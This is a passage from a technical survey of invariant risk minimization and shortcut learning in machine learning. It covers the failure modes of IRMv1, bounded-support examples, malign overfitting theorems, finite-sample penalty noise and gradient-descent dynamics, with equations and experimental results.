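| Predictor | Output if $X_2 = 1$ | Output if $X_2 = -1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
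| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on color more than ERM does. Its penalty depends on a single number per environment, the gradient with respect to a rescaling of the output, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel. For instance, when the bits disagree, the IRMv1 rule outputs 0.29, while the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. Full IRM allows any function as the last layer, so this mismatch rules out the IRMv1 solution. Adding environments does not help IRMv1 if the color differs from the label in less than 28% of cases in each of them.

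This gap between IRMv1 and full IRM cannot appear for linear features when the variables are jointly Gaussian. The best prediction of the label from such a feature is linear, so testing only linear last layers gives the same result as testing all last layers. A linear-Gaussian analysis therefore cannot show whether a failure comes from the invariance principle or from its usual approximation.

Solving the equations also shows why the original ColoredMNIST experiment did not reveal the problem. The misleading zero-penalty rules exist only if the digit bit is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time, and in the original dataset it is wrong 25% of the time. Accuracy does not reveal the failure either, because all three predictors in the table predict the sign of $X_1$. They are therefore right in 90% of cases in every environment and differ only in their confidence.

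Kamath and colleagues then trained small networks on colored digits with the failing parameters, 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but still did about as well, whereas the exact solution would have done worse. The predicted harm became clearer when they gave the network the grayscale image and the color separately.

Even full IRM can select the worse of two invariant rules. In another of their examples, two features each support an invariant rule, but no invariant rule uses both. One feature is informative more often in the training environments than it may be at test time. IRM selects the rule based on that feature because its training loss is lower, although the rule based on the other feature has better worst-case performance. The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues excludes this situation by fixing the distribution of the invariant features.

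### Features with bounded support

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that ERM and IRM can both fail when environmental features take values at test time that they never took in training.

Their simplest example has an invariant feature $x_c$ that is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and an environmental feature $x_e$ that is 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

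$$w_c x_c + w_e x_e \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(w_c + w_e).$$

If $w_c > |w_e|$, the rule makes no errors on any training environment, however often the two features agree. Every such rule therefore solves both ERM and IRM when the loss counts errors, and even infinitely many such environments would not narrow the choice. For example, if $w_c = 1$ and $w_e = 0.5$, the cutoff is 0.75. The rule makes no errors as long as $x_e$ is 0 or 1, but if $x_e$ is 2 in a new environment, the rule gives an example with $x_c = 0$ a score of 1 and misclassifies it.

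Their Theorem 3 generalizes the example to linear classification with bounded features. It assumes that the invariant features separate the classes with a margin, apart from random label noise, and stay within their training support. ERM and IRM both succeed if the invariant and environmental features stay within their joint training support, and both fail if the environmental features leave their own training support. If the invariant features leave their training support, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but differ outside it.

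This failure cannot occur with Gaussian features. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so the support of every environment is the whole space, and no test point can lie outside it. The two classes also overlap, so every linear rule makes some errors and any change in a useful weight affects the loss. The weight on a shortcut is therefore never undetermined in the way $w_e$ is above.

The reason for using the shortcut also differs. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the environmental features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack, so using them lowers the training loss. In the example of Ahuja and colleagues, they add no information, but using them does not raise the training loss either. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labeled photographs are like this, since people label the animal and not the grass. If so, a network trained on photographs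 could fail as the linear-Gaussian theory predicts, but for a different reason. More environments would then help only by widening the range of backgrounds.

Their experiments on artificial linear problems support the distinction. In a problem where the invariant features determine the label, IRM's test error was 45% with three training environments and 46% with six. In a problem where they do not, going from three environments to six reduced IRM's test error from 48% to 14% and ERM's from 48% to 33%. For the first kind of problem, they add a penalty on the entropy of the output (in practice, its variance), which discourages the use of superfluous features. Adding this penalty to ERM reduced the test error to 0% with three environments and 2% with six.

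### Nonlinear observations

Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider the case where the input is any injective function of the hidden features and the featurizer can be any function. In Theorem 6.1, they construct a predictor that uses the environmental features everywhere except near the training data. The construction, with environmental variance 1 and a constant $\epsilon > 1$, is as follows.

1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around its mirror image $-\mu_e$, the mean for the other label.
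2. Let the featurizer recover the hidden features from the input. If $z_e$ lies in one of the balls, output $(z_c, 0)$; otherwise, output $(z_c, z_e)$.
3. Use the last layer that ERM would learn on $(z_c, z_e)$. Its weights on $z_c$ are those of the optimal invariant predictor.

A Gaussian sample in $d_e$ dimensions usually lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, so a somewhat larger ball contains nearly all of an environment's data. The share of training points outside the balls is at most

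$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right).$$

With $d_e = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 4 in a million. On all other training points, the predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny because it is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$ times a factor that grows only moderately with the dimension. V-REx does not rule out the predictor either, because the predictor's error rate can differ between environments by at most $p_\epsilon$.

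In a new environment that meets the theorem's distance condition, nearly all points fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. The distance need not be extreme. For example, two means drawn at random from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart. The squared distance from a new point to an old mean is about $200 + 100 = 300$, while the squared radius of the ball is 200. If the new environment reverses the training correlations strongly enough, and the ERM weights suited every training environment reasonably well, the error rate exceeds 97.5%, minus a small correction for points that still land inside a ball.

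In the linear theorem, each environment in a new direction removes one way to build a shortcut, but here it only adds two more balls. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole space of possible environments, and they expect that ERM would do just as well in that case.

The result depends on high dimension. With $\epsilon = 2$ and a single environmental dimension, the bound allows 88% of training points to lie outside the balls, so the theorem is of little use for a shortcut as simple as color. The result also relies on environments that barely overlap, which, as Kamath and colleagues point out, lets the featurizer memorize them. Gaussian environments formally share the same support, but in 100 dimensions the data from each one fall in a region where the others almost never produce points. A linear featurizer has to treat all these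 regions alike, but a nonlinear one can switch between them, as it could if the supports did not overlap.

### Whether training finds the switching predictor

Theorem 6.1 proves that the switching predictor exists and scores almost as well as an invariant one, but not that gradient descent finds it. Gradient descent may not find it, because at most about four examples in a training set of a million would be expected to lie outside the balls, so learning or avoiding the switch has almost no effect on the training loss. What a network does far from its training data depends on its architecture and the implicit bias of training, and the theorem assumes nothing about either.

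No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether trained networks behave this way. One could test this by planting a high-dimensional shortcut in the data, training a network with IRM, and then gradually moving the environmental features away from their training means while keeping the invariant features fixed. The construction predicts that the network would not rely on the shortcut at first, but would suddenly start to at a distance of order $\sqrt{d_e}$. A network that had learned an ordinary shortcut would rely on it from the start.

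There is evidence that the choice of optimizer can determine which solution a network reaches. Huh and Baidya trained networks on images made of two overlaid wave patterns. The orientation of the coarse pattern was the invariant feature, and the orientation of the fine pattern was the shortcut. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 reached 52% test accuracy, little better than ERM at 50%. They observed that training with the penalty often drove networks to output zero for every input. When they imposed the same constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts multipliers during training instead of relying on a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1's accuracy rose to 77%. MRI-v1 reached 85–86% with both methods. A poor result for IRMv1 in a network is therefore not enough to show that the objective has a bad optimum.

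### Positive results and their assumptions

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, prove that neural networks can recover a nonlinear invariant relationship from as few as two environments. They assume that

$$Y = m^*(X_{S^*}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_e[\varepsilon \mid X_{S^*}] = 0 \ \text{ in every environment},$$

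where $S^*$ is an unknown subset of the observed variables and $m^*$ an unknown function.

FAIR-NN trains a predictor against one adversarial network per environment. Each adversary is trained to predict the predictor's error in its environment, using only the variables that the predictor uses. If it succeeds, the best prediction from those variables in that environment differs from the predictor's output, and the predictor is penalized. Unlike the IRMv1 gradient, this penalty tests the whole function, so errors cannot cancel as they do in the two-bit example.

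The main condition is that any set of variables that would bias the pooled regression must give different best predictions in at least two environments. When this holds and the penalty is strong enough, FAIR-NN eventually estimates $m^*$ about as accurately as if $S^*$ were known.

Two environments can suffice because the method selects variables and does not mix them. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, with environmental means $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the shortcut was the sum $z_1 + z_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are observed, a selection method can use neither, one or both. Every choice that includes an environmental feature gives different best predictions in the two environments, so the method keeps only the invariant feature (leaving aside the technical requirement that variables be bounded). In a photograph, however, a network has to build the invariant features by mixing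 pixels, and the guarantee does not cover that step.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) studies nonlinear regression with kernels, a class of methods based on similarities between inputs. It concludes that the direct causes of $Y$ are the smallest invariant set of variables, provided the environments meet two conditions. They are not the only invariant set, because any set that contains them and none of the effects of $Y$ is also invariant. This ambiguity matters more for finding causes than for prediction, since the extra variables add no information about $Y$ once the direct causes are known.

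*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a positive result for hidden features. Its method, iCaRL, first fits a generative model of the inputs to recover the hidden features up to simple transformations, then identifies which of them directly cause the label, and finally trains a predictor on those causes. The method assumes that the hidden features, given the label and the environment, follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. It also assumes that there are no unobserved common causes and that the process that turns hidden features into inputs is the same in every environment. The IRM objective does not use the information these assumptions provide, so the result does not show that IRM avoids the failure in Theorem 6.1.

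Kamath and colleagues prove a positive result for full IRM. Suppose inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities vary analytically (very smoothly) with the parameters of the environment. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant over the whole family. This is because there are only finitely many essentially different featurizers, and two typical environments are enough to rule out each one that is not invariant. In the linear-Gaussian model, by contrast, featurizers can use a continuum of directions. For the linear version of IRM, their proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

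### Solutions that are hard to compute

Even when the invariant solution is unique and the data distribution is known exactly, finding that solution may take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with two environments whose covariances are known exactly. They prove that deciding whether some set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when the data identify the invariant solution, and also when the goal is only a reasonably accurate predictor. They also note that the guarantee for FAIR-NN applies only to the global optimum of its objective. Gradient-based training does well in practice but may not reach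 that optimum.

Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for samples instead of exact covariances. They construct problems with one invariant direction and as few as two environments. Exhaustive search finds the direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard.

Both results concern worst cases. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, ISR-Mean recovers the invariant features from class means using simple linear algebra, given enough environments. Computational hardness therefore cannot explain why a network fails on data from that model, though it could matter for data with less convenient structure.

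## Theory for finite samples and models that fit every training point

A learner with a finite training set can only estimate an invariance penalty, and a model with enough parameters can reduce that estimate to zero without being invariant. These problems don't arise with unlimited data, but they can make IRM fail even when there are more environments than environmental dimensions.

### Examples per environment

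In the three-variable regression from the first section, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a true IRMv1 penalty of zero, but in a sample the average gradient differs from zero by chance, so its square is positive. With $n$ examples per environment, the expected penalty is $4\sigma^4/n$ in each, or $2000/n$ in total for the two environments. At $n = 1000$ that is 2.0, compared with 0.91 for the ERM rule, so the rule that uses the shortcut has the lower penalty on average. $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has the lower expected penalty only above about 2,600 examples per environment. A learner could still adjust the coefficients and find a rule close to $\hat{Y} = X_1$ with a smaller sample penalty, but at $n = 1000$ the penalty is a poor way to choose between rules.

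Splitting a fixed dataset into more environments increases the noise in the summed penalty. With $N$ examples split equally among $E$ environments, the expected noise is proportional to $E^2/N$. More environments rule out more shortcuts, but each environment is then estimated less precisely. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a method that selects invariant variables. If the set of environments is fixed and the number of examples in each grows, the method finds the right variables, provided the environments identify them. If the number of environments grows but each has few examples, the estimates within each environment remain biased. The paper therefore suggests merging similar environments when data are scarce.

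Adding environments can still help beyond increasing the sample size. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports that, in simulations with up to five environments, its invariance method improved with each added environment, and the larger sample did not fully explain the improvement. A regression on the pooled data gained little.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculated how many examples IRM needs. They allow the penalty to be as large as a small slack $\epsilon$. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, IRM comes within $\nu$ of the best achievable risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples exceeds

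$$\max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are bounds on the loss and its gradient, and $\kappa$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's penalty and the limit $\epsilon$. ERM needs only the term with $\nu$, with a slightly smaller logarithm. The extra term makes the sample large enough to determine correctly whether each candidate's penalty is within the limit. Since $\kappa$ is at most $\epsilon$, this term grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^2$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

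The value of the extra data depends on the kind of shift. If the best prediction from the full input is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM converge to the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If the label causes some of the features, or shares a hidden cause with them, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. IRM gets within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant solution in the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study. By these bounds, halving that distance takes sixteen times as many examples. The guarantee also requires on the order of $n^p$ environments for $n$ input dimensions and polynomials of degree $p$. In their experiments on four variants of ColoredMNIST, IRM did much better than ERM on the three where the label caused some of the features or shared a hidden cause with them, and about the same on the fourth.

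A guarantee that requires the sample penalty to be close to the true penalty for every candidate is of no use for a network that can fit any labels. Any candidate that fits the sample exactly can have a sample penalty of practically zero, even if its true penalty is large.

### How the penalty vanishes

For a classifier $f$ with the logistic loss, write $m = y f(x)$ for the margin on an example, which is positive when the classifier is right. The IRMv1 gradient in environment $e$ is

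$$\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot f) = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}\right].$$

If $f$ classifies every training example correctly, multiplying it by a large constant makes every margin large, and the gradient shrinks almost exponentially as the margins grow. The penalty, which is the squared gradient, is about 0.001 when all margins are 5. When they are 10, it is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so even $\lambda = 10{,}000$ adds only 0.002 per environment to the objective. This holds whichever features $f$ uses. But $f$ will misclassify some new examples from the same environments, and multiplying $f$ by a large constant makes the gradient on those examples larger. The true penalty can therefore be large while the training penalty is almost zero.

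The IRM penalty is also small when a model fits the training data closely but not exactly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the summed training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in every environment is at most $2L_\Phi\delta$, where $L_\Phi$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the multiplier $w$. For squared error, labels of $\pm 1$ and a close fit, $L_\Phi$ is about 2, so a training risk of 0.01 limits the penalty to about 0.04. The paper proposes squaring the gradient for each example before averaging, so that errors of opposite sign cannot cancel, and giving extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty. It reports better results than other IRM variants on four image datasets. But under squared error, the new penalty is also zero when a model fits every label exactly, so any benefit must come from models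 that do not fit exactly or from the path that training takes.

Earlier work had shown that IRMv1 cannot distinguish between solutions with zero loss. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved which of these solutions it selects for linear classifiers on separable data, with losses such as the logistic loss. As a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks to zero, the IRMv1 solution converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, and so does the ERM solution. The proof does not cover gradient descent, because the IRMv1 objective is not convex, but in their simulations IRMv1 came very close to the maximum-margin solution without any weight penalty.

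### Why the widest margin can favor a shortcut

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains the preference for shortcuts by counting the examples a model has to memorize. In its linear model, each input has one invariant feature, one shortcut and many noise features. The noise in each training example is nearly unique to it, so a classifier can use that noise to fit the example without changing its other predictions. Memorizing examples this way requires extra weight, and the maximum-margin classifier fits the data with the least total weight.

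A classifier that relies on an accurate shortcut has to memorize only the minority of examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. One that relies on a noisier invariant feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all examples. If the minority is small enough, the classifier that relies on the shortcut needs less weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier can then have an error of at least two thirds on some group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. A classifier trained with equal weight on each group, and without noise features it could use to memorize examples, has an error below one quarter on every group. The proof requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001, a much smaller share than in their experiments.

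One of those experiments trained a deep network, a ResNet-10, to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups equally. As they made the network wider, its average error fell, but its error on the worst group rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for networks that fit all the training data. When they replaced the shortcut with noise in artificial data, larger models no longer did harm, which supports their explanation.

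Reweighting does not change the maximum-margin solution, but removing examples does. Discarding majority examples until all groups were the same size left 3.4% of CelebA, and a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses memorization to find the minority examples. The method slightly alters each training image and records whether a fully trained network changes its prediction. Waterbirds is a set of composite images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Using these records to rebalance the Waterbirds data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

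### The malign overfitting theorem

The maximum-margin classifier is only one way to fit the training data, and another learning rule might avoid the shortcut. Wald and colleagues prove that no such rule works reliably, even in a simple Gaussian mixture. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The invariant direction $\mu_c$ and the shortcut direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular. Only $\theta$, a number between $-1$ and 1, changes with the environment. The learner gets $N_1$ examples from an environment with $\theta = \theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ from one with $\theta = \theta_2$. The dimension $d$ is larger than the total number of examples $N$. With two environments and one shortcut direction, the data meet the environment threshold, so IRM would succeed with unlimited data.

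A linear classifier $w$ has the error rate

$$\epsilon_\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $t$. The robust error is the maximum over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1. It is at least 50% if $w$ aligns with $\mu_s$ at least as strongly as with $\mu_c$, because $\theta = -1$ then makes the numerator zero or negative. A small weight on the shortcut does little harm here, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues allow shortcuts of any strength. In this model V-REx and several fairness criteria also come down to the same requirement, $\langle w,\mu_s\rangle = 0$.

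To exclude classifiers that fit the data by adding a special case for each example, the theorem requires a positive normalized margin $\gamma$:

$$\frac{y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle}{\|w\|} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d} \quad \text{for every training example.}$$

The factor $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of an input vector, so $\gamma$ is the margin relative to that length.

Theorem 1 applies to any sample sizes above 65, any $\gamma \le 1/(4\sqrt{N})$, any target error $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For each such choice there are lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, a noise level and a dimension for which all three of these statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

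1. **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage algorithm, described below, has a robust error below $\epsilon$.
2. **Interpolation is attainable.** The simple average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples fits all of them, with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
3. **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier that a learner obtains from the data and that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

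Some invariant classifiers, including $\mu_c$ itself, fit all the training data, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

### Why memorizing brings the shortcut back

The proof of the third statement compares the classifier's alignment with $\mu_s$ and with $\mu_c$. Here $w$ has length 1, and the noise is scaled so that $\sigma^2 d = 1$.

1. Write $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i + w_\perp$, where $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to every training example. The data carry no information about where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point outside their own span, so in high dimensions $w_\perp$ is almost perpendicular to both and hardly matters.

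2. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the $\beta_i$ in the two environments. Up to small noise terms,
$$\langle w,\mu_c\rangle \approx \|\mu_c\|^2(B_1 + B_2), \qquad \langle w,\mu_s\rangle \approx \|\mu_s\|^2(B_1 + \theta_2 B_2).$$

3. High-dimensional noise makes the examples nearly perpendicular to one another, so the margin on each example comes mostly from its own coefficient. Fitting the whole first environment therefore requires many positive coefficients, and $B_1 + \theta_2 B_2$ is at least $N_1\gamma/4$.

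4. Since $w$ has length 1, $B_2$ can be at most of order $\sqrt{N_2}$. Up to constants, this gives
$$\frac{\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle} \gtrsim \frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)}.$$

If the shortcut is strong enough, this ratio exceeds 1 and the robust error is at least 50%. A linear classifier memorizes an example by adding a multiple of it to its weights, which also adds the example's shortcut. The classifier could cancel the shortcut with negative coefficients on examples from the first environment only by getting those examples wrong.

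The condition on $\theta_2$ matters because, if the environments are equally large and the shortcut reverses completely between them ($\theta_2 = -1$), the shortcuts cancel in the average of $y_i x_i$. That average can fit every training example and still be nearly invariant. The theorem covers $\theta_2 = -1$ only if the second environment supplies fewer than about one in 4,600 examples. The theorem also requires a strong shortcut. With $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$ and the largest $\gamma$ it allows, the constants in the proof make $\mu_s$ about nine times as long as $\mu_c$, although these constants are probably not tight.

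### An algorithm that avoids the problem

The two-stage algorithm applies the invariance constraint only to data that the classifier has not already fitted:

1. Split the data from each environment in half. In the first half, average $y_i x_i$ separately for each environment to get two classifiers, $w_1$ and $w_2$.
2. Use the other half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for the combined classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. Make its score for the correct labels as high as possible, on the condition that its average output on positive examples is the same in both environments.

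With unlimited data, the condition becomes $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$. If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, for example, the solution is $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$. The combination is then

$$-0.5(\mu_c + \mu_s) + (\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s) = 0.5\mu_c,$$

and the shortcut cancels. Two numbers are far too few to memorize the second half of the data, so the constraint keeps its force. Retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data relies on a similar separation.

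### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues tested the theory on data from their model with $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and a shortcut twice as long as the invariant signal. They increased the dimension, adjusted the noise to match, and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and other invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Above about 100 dimensions, they began to fit all the training data. As the dimension grew further, their robust accuracy approached ERM's, and IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not fit all the training data and remained robust.

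Two of the methods, CORAL and MMD, also failed, even though they match feature distributions across environments and did not maximize the margin. This supports the theorem's conclusion that the problem is not limited to maximum-margin solutions. The failure also occurred with a much weaker shortcut than the constants in the proof require.

The noise levels in these simulations allow benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data exactly and still predicts well on new data from the same distribution. Good results on such data therefore do not rule out malign overfitting. For regression with ERM, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can reduce the loss on new data from the training distribution. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, shows that adding an intercept to a linear classifier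 does not change the conditions for benign overfitting when the noise is equal in all directions, though it can make them stricter for other kinds of noise.

Wald and colleagues ran an image test on Waterbirds. They passed each of the 4,795 training images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, expanded its 512 outputs into $d$ random nonlinear features and fitted a logistic regression on them. They added a fairness penalty on the gap between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed. The penalty reduced this gap while $d$ was small, but stopped working at around $d = 1000$, where the classifier began to fit all the training data. With the two-stage algorithm, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average at every $d$. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of random features with group reweighting. Their lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with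 90 features, while the lowest among models that fit all the training data was 42.4%.

The Waterbirds experiment shows that the effect does not require exactly Gaussian features. But it fitted a linear model on fixed features, so it could not show whether a network that learns its own features would behave the same way. The penalty also differed from IRMv1 and used labels for the shortcut, which invariance methods usually lack.

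### The argument from the simplest case

Wald and colleagues argue that learning rules that fail in their simple setting are "not likely to succeed in more complicated, real-world settings". This argument is sound for theoretical guarantees, because any theorem showing that a method that always fits its training data achieves invariance needs an additional assumption that excludes their Gaussian mixture. Calling the data "simple" or "linear" is not enough to exclude it.

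The theory is weaker as a prediction about natural data, because the simple setting is in some ways unusually hard. The directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, so the learner has no built-in bias toward either one, whereas a convolutional or pretrained network is biased toward some features. If animals are easier for the network to recognize than backgrounds, it may learn the invariant feature anyway, and if backgrounds are easier, it may do worse than the theory predicts. A network may also be able to memorize an unusual photograph by a detail unique to it, without giving more weight to the background. This resembles the special cases that the margin condition excludes.

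The CelebA results also show that large networks can be robust when the groups are balanced. Fitting the training data is therefore not enough to make a network rely on a shortcut. The shortcut must also help the network fit the data. Wald and colleagues expect their result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but leave the proof to future work.

When a deep network fails, measuring the IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments would help identify the cause. If a shortcut survives because there are too few environments, the penalty should be close to zero on both training and held-out data. In malign overfitting, it is close to zero only on the training data. Stopping training before the network fits every example should help with malign overfitting, but would not remove a shortcut that satisfies the invariance constraint.

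## Theory of how networks learn features during training

The linear-Gaussian theorems compare finished solutions. Other theoretical work tracks how a model's weights change at each training step, usually in a network small enough to analyze on paper. In these models, the outcome can depend on when training stops, when the invariance penalty is introduced and which environments each batch of data comes from.

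### Shortcuts that add no information

In the bounded-feature example of Ahuja and colleagues, the invariant feature determines the label, so ERM can ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why ERM relies on shortcuts even in such cases. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. The shortcut has its own input coordinate, takes one of two values in training, and is independent of the invariant features given the label.

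The simplest such task has only four possible inputs. The invariant feature equals the label $y = \pm 1$, while the shortcut equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut for any $p$ below 1. Gradient descent eventually converges to that classifier, but extremely slowly. Let $w_1$ be the weight on the invariant feature and $w_2$ the weight on the shortcut. With the exponential loss $e^{-y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}$ and very small steps, the weights follow

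$$\dot w_1 = e^{-w_1}\left(p\,e^{-w_2} + (1-p)\,e^{w_2}\right), \qquad \dot w_2 = e^{-w_1}\left(p\,e^{-w_2} - (1-p)\,e^{w_2}\right).$$

Suppose the shortcut is right in a fraction $p = 10/11$ of examples. Starting from zero, the shortcut's weight $w_2$ at first grows at $2p-1$, or 82%, of the speed of $w_1$. It then levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.15$, while $w_1$ keeps growing, but only like $\ln(0.57\,t)$, where $t$ is the training time. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ therefore only halves, from about 0.18 to 0.09, between $t = 1000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

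This reliance causes no errors while the shortcut keeps its original size, because $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$. At $t = 1000$, a reversed shortcut causes errors once it is more than 5.5 times as large as in training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same $1/\ln t$ decay holds for easy tasks with more invariant features, as long as the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. They call the cause a statistical skew because it comes from the unequal numbers of examples.

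A second cause, which they call a geometric skew, remains however long training lasts. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits using only invariant features, larger training sets required larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare, hard examples. Fitting the majority of examples, in which the shortcut agrees with the label, then requires larger weights than fitting the small minority in which it disagrees.

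For example, let the invariant feature be $4y$ for typical examples and $y$ for rare hard ones, and let the shortcut be $2$ or $-2$. Suppose the minority, where the shortcut is reversed, is too small to include any hard examples. The weights $(1, 0)$ ignore the shortcut and give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. The weights $(0.4, 0.3)$ also do this and are half as long, so the maximum-margin classifier uses them. A hard example with a reversed shortcut then scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and is misclassified. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar explanation, but in theirs, relying on the invariant feature takes longer weights because the classifier has to memorize noisy examples.

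Nagarajan and colleagues also bound the shortcut's weight in general. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the invariant weights needed for the minority, divided by the length needed for all the data. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ satisfies, in simplified form,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \ \le\ w_{\mathrm{sp}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

If $\kappa = 0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example with a score near 1. If $\kappa = 0.95$, the weight is at most about 0.05.

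To test the effect of statistical skew in networks, they made two copies of each training image, one whose shortcut agreed with the label and one whose shortcut disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the shortcut must come from the unequal numbers. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were both less robust to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data.

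Their evidence for geometric skews in networks is less direct, because they could not remove the skew without changing anything else. When they added a line to CIFAR-10 images and made its color predict the class only in training, a ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy at test time. In another experiment, most training images of cats and dogs had a blue tint and all test images had a green one. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points, although the tint was unrelated to the label. The researchers attributed this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels.

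These results concern ERM, but IRMv1 may offer little protection in such tasks. The model fits every example, so the penalty shrinks as the weights grow.

### How quickly a small network learns each feature

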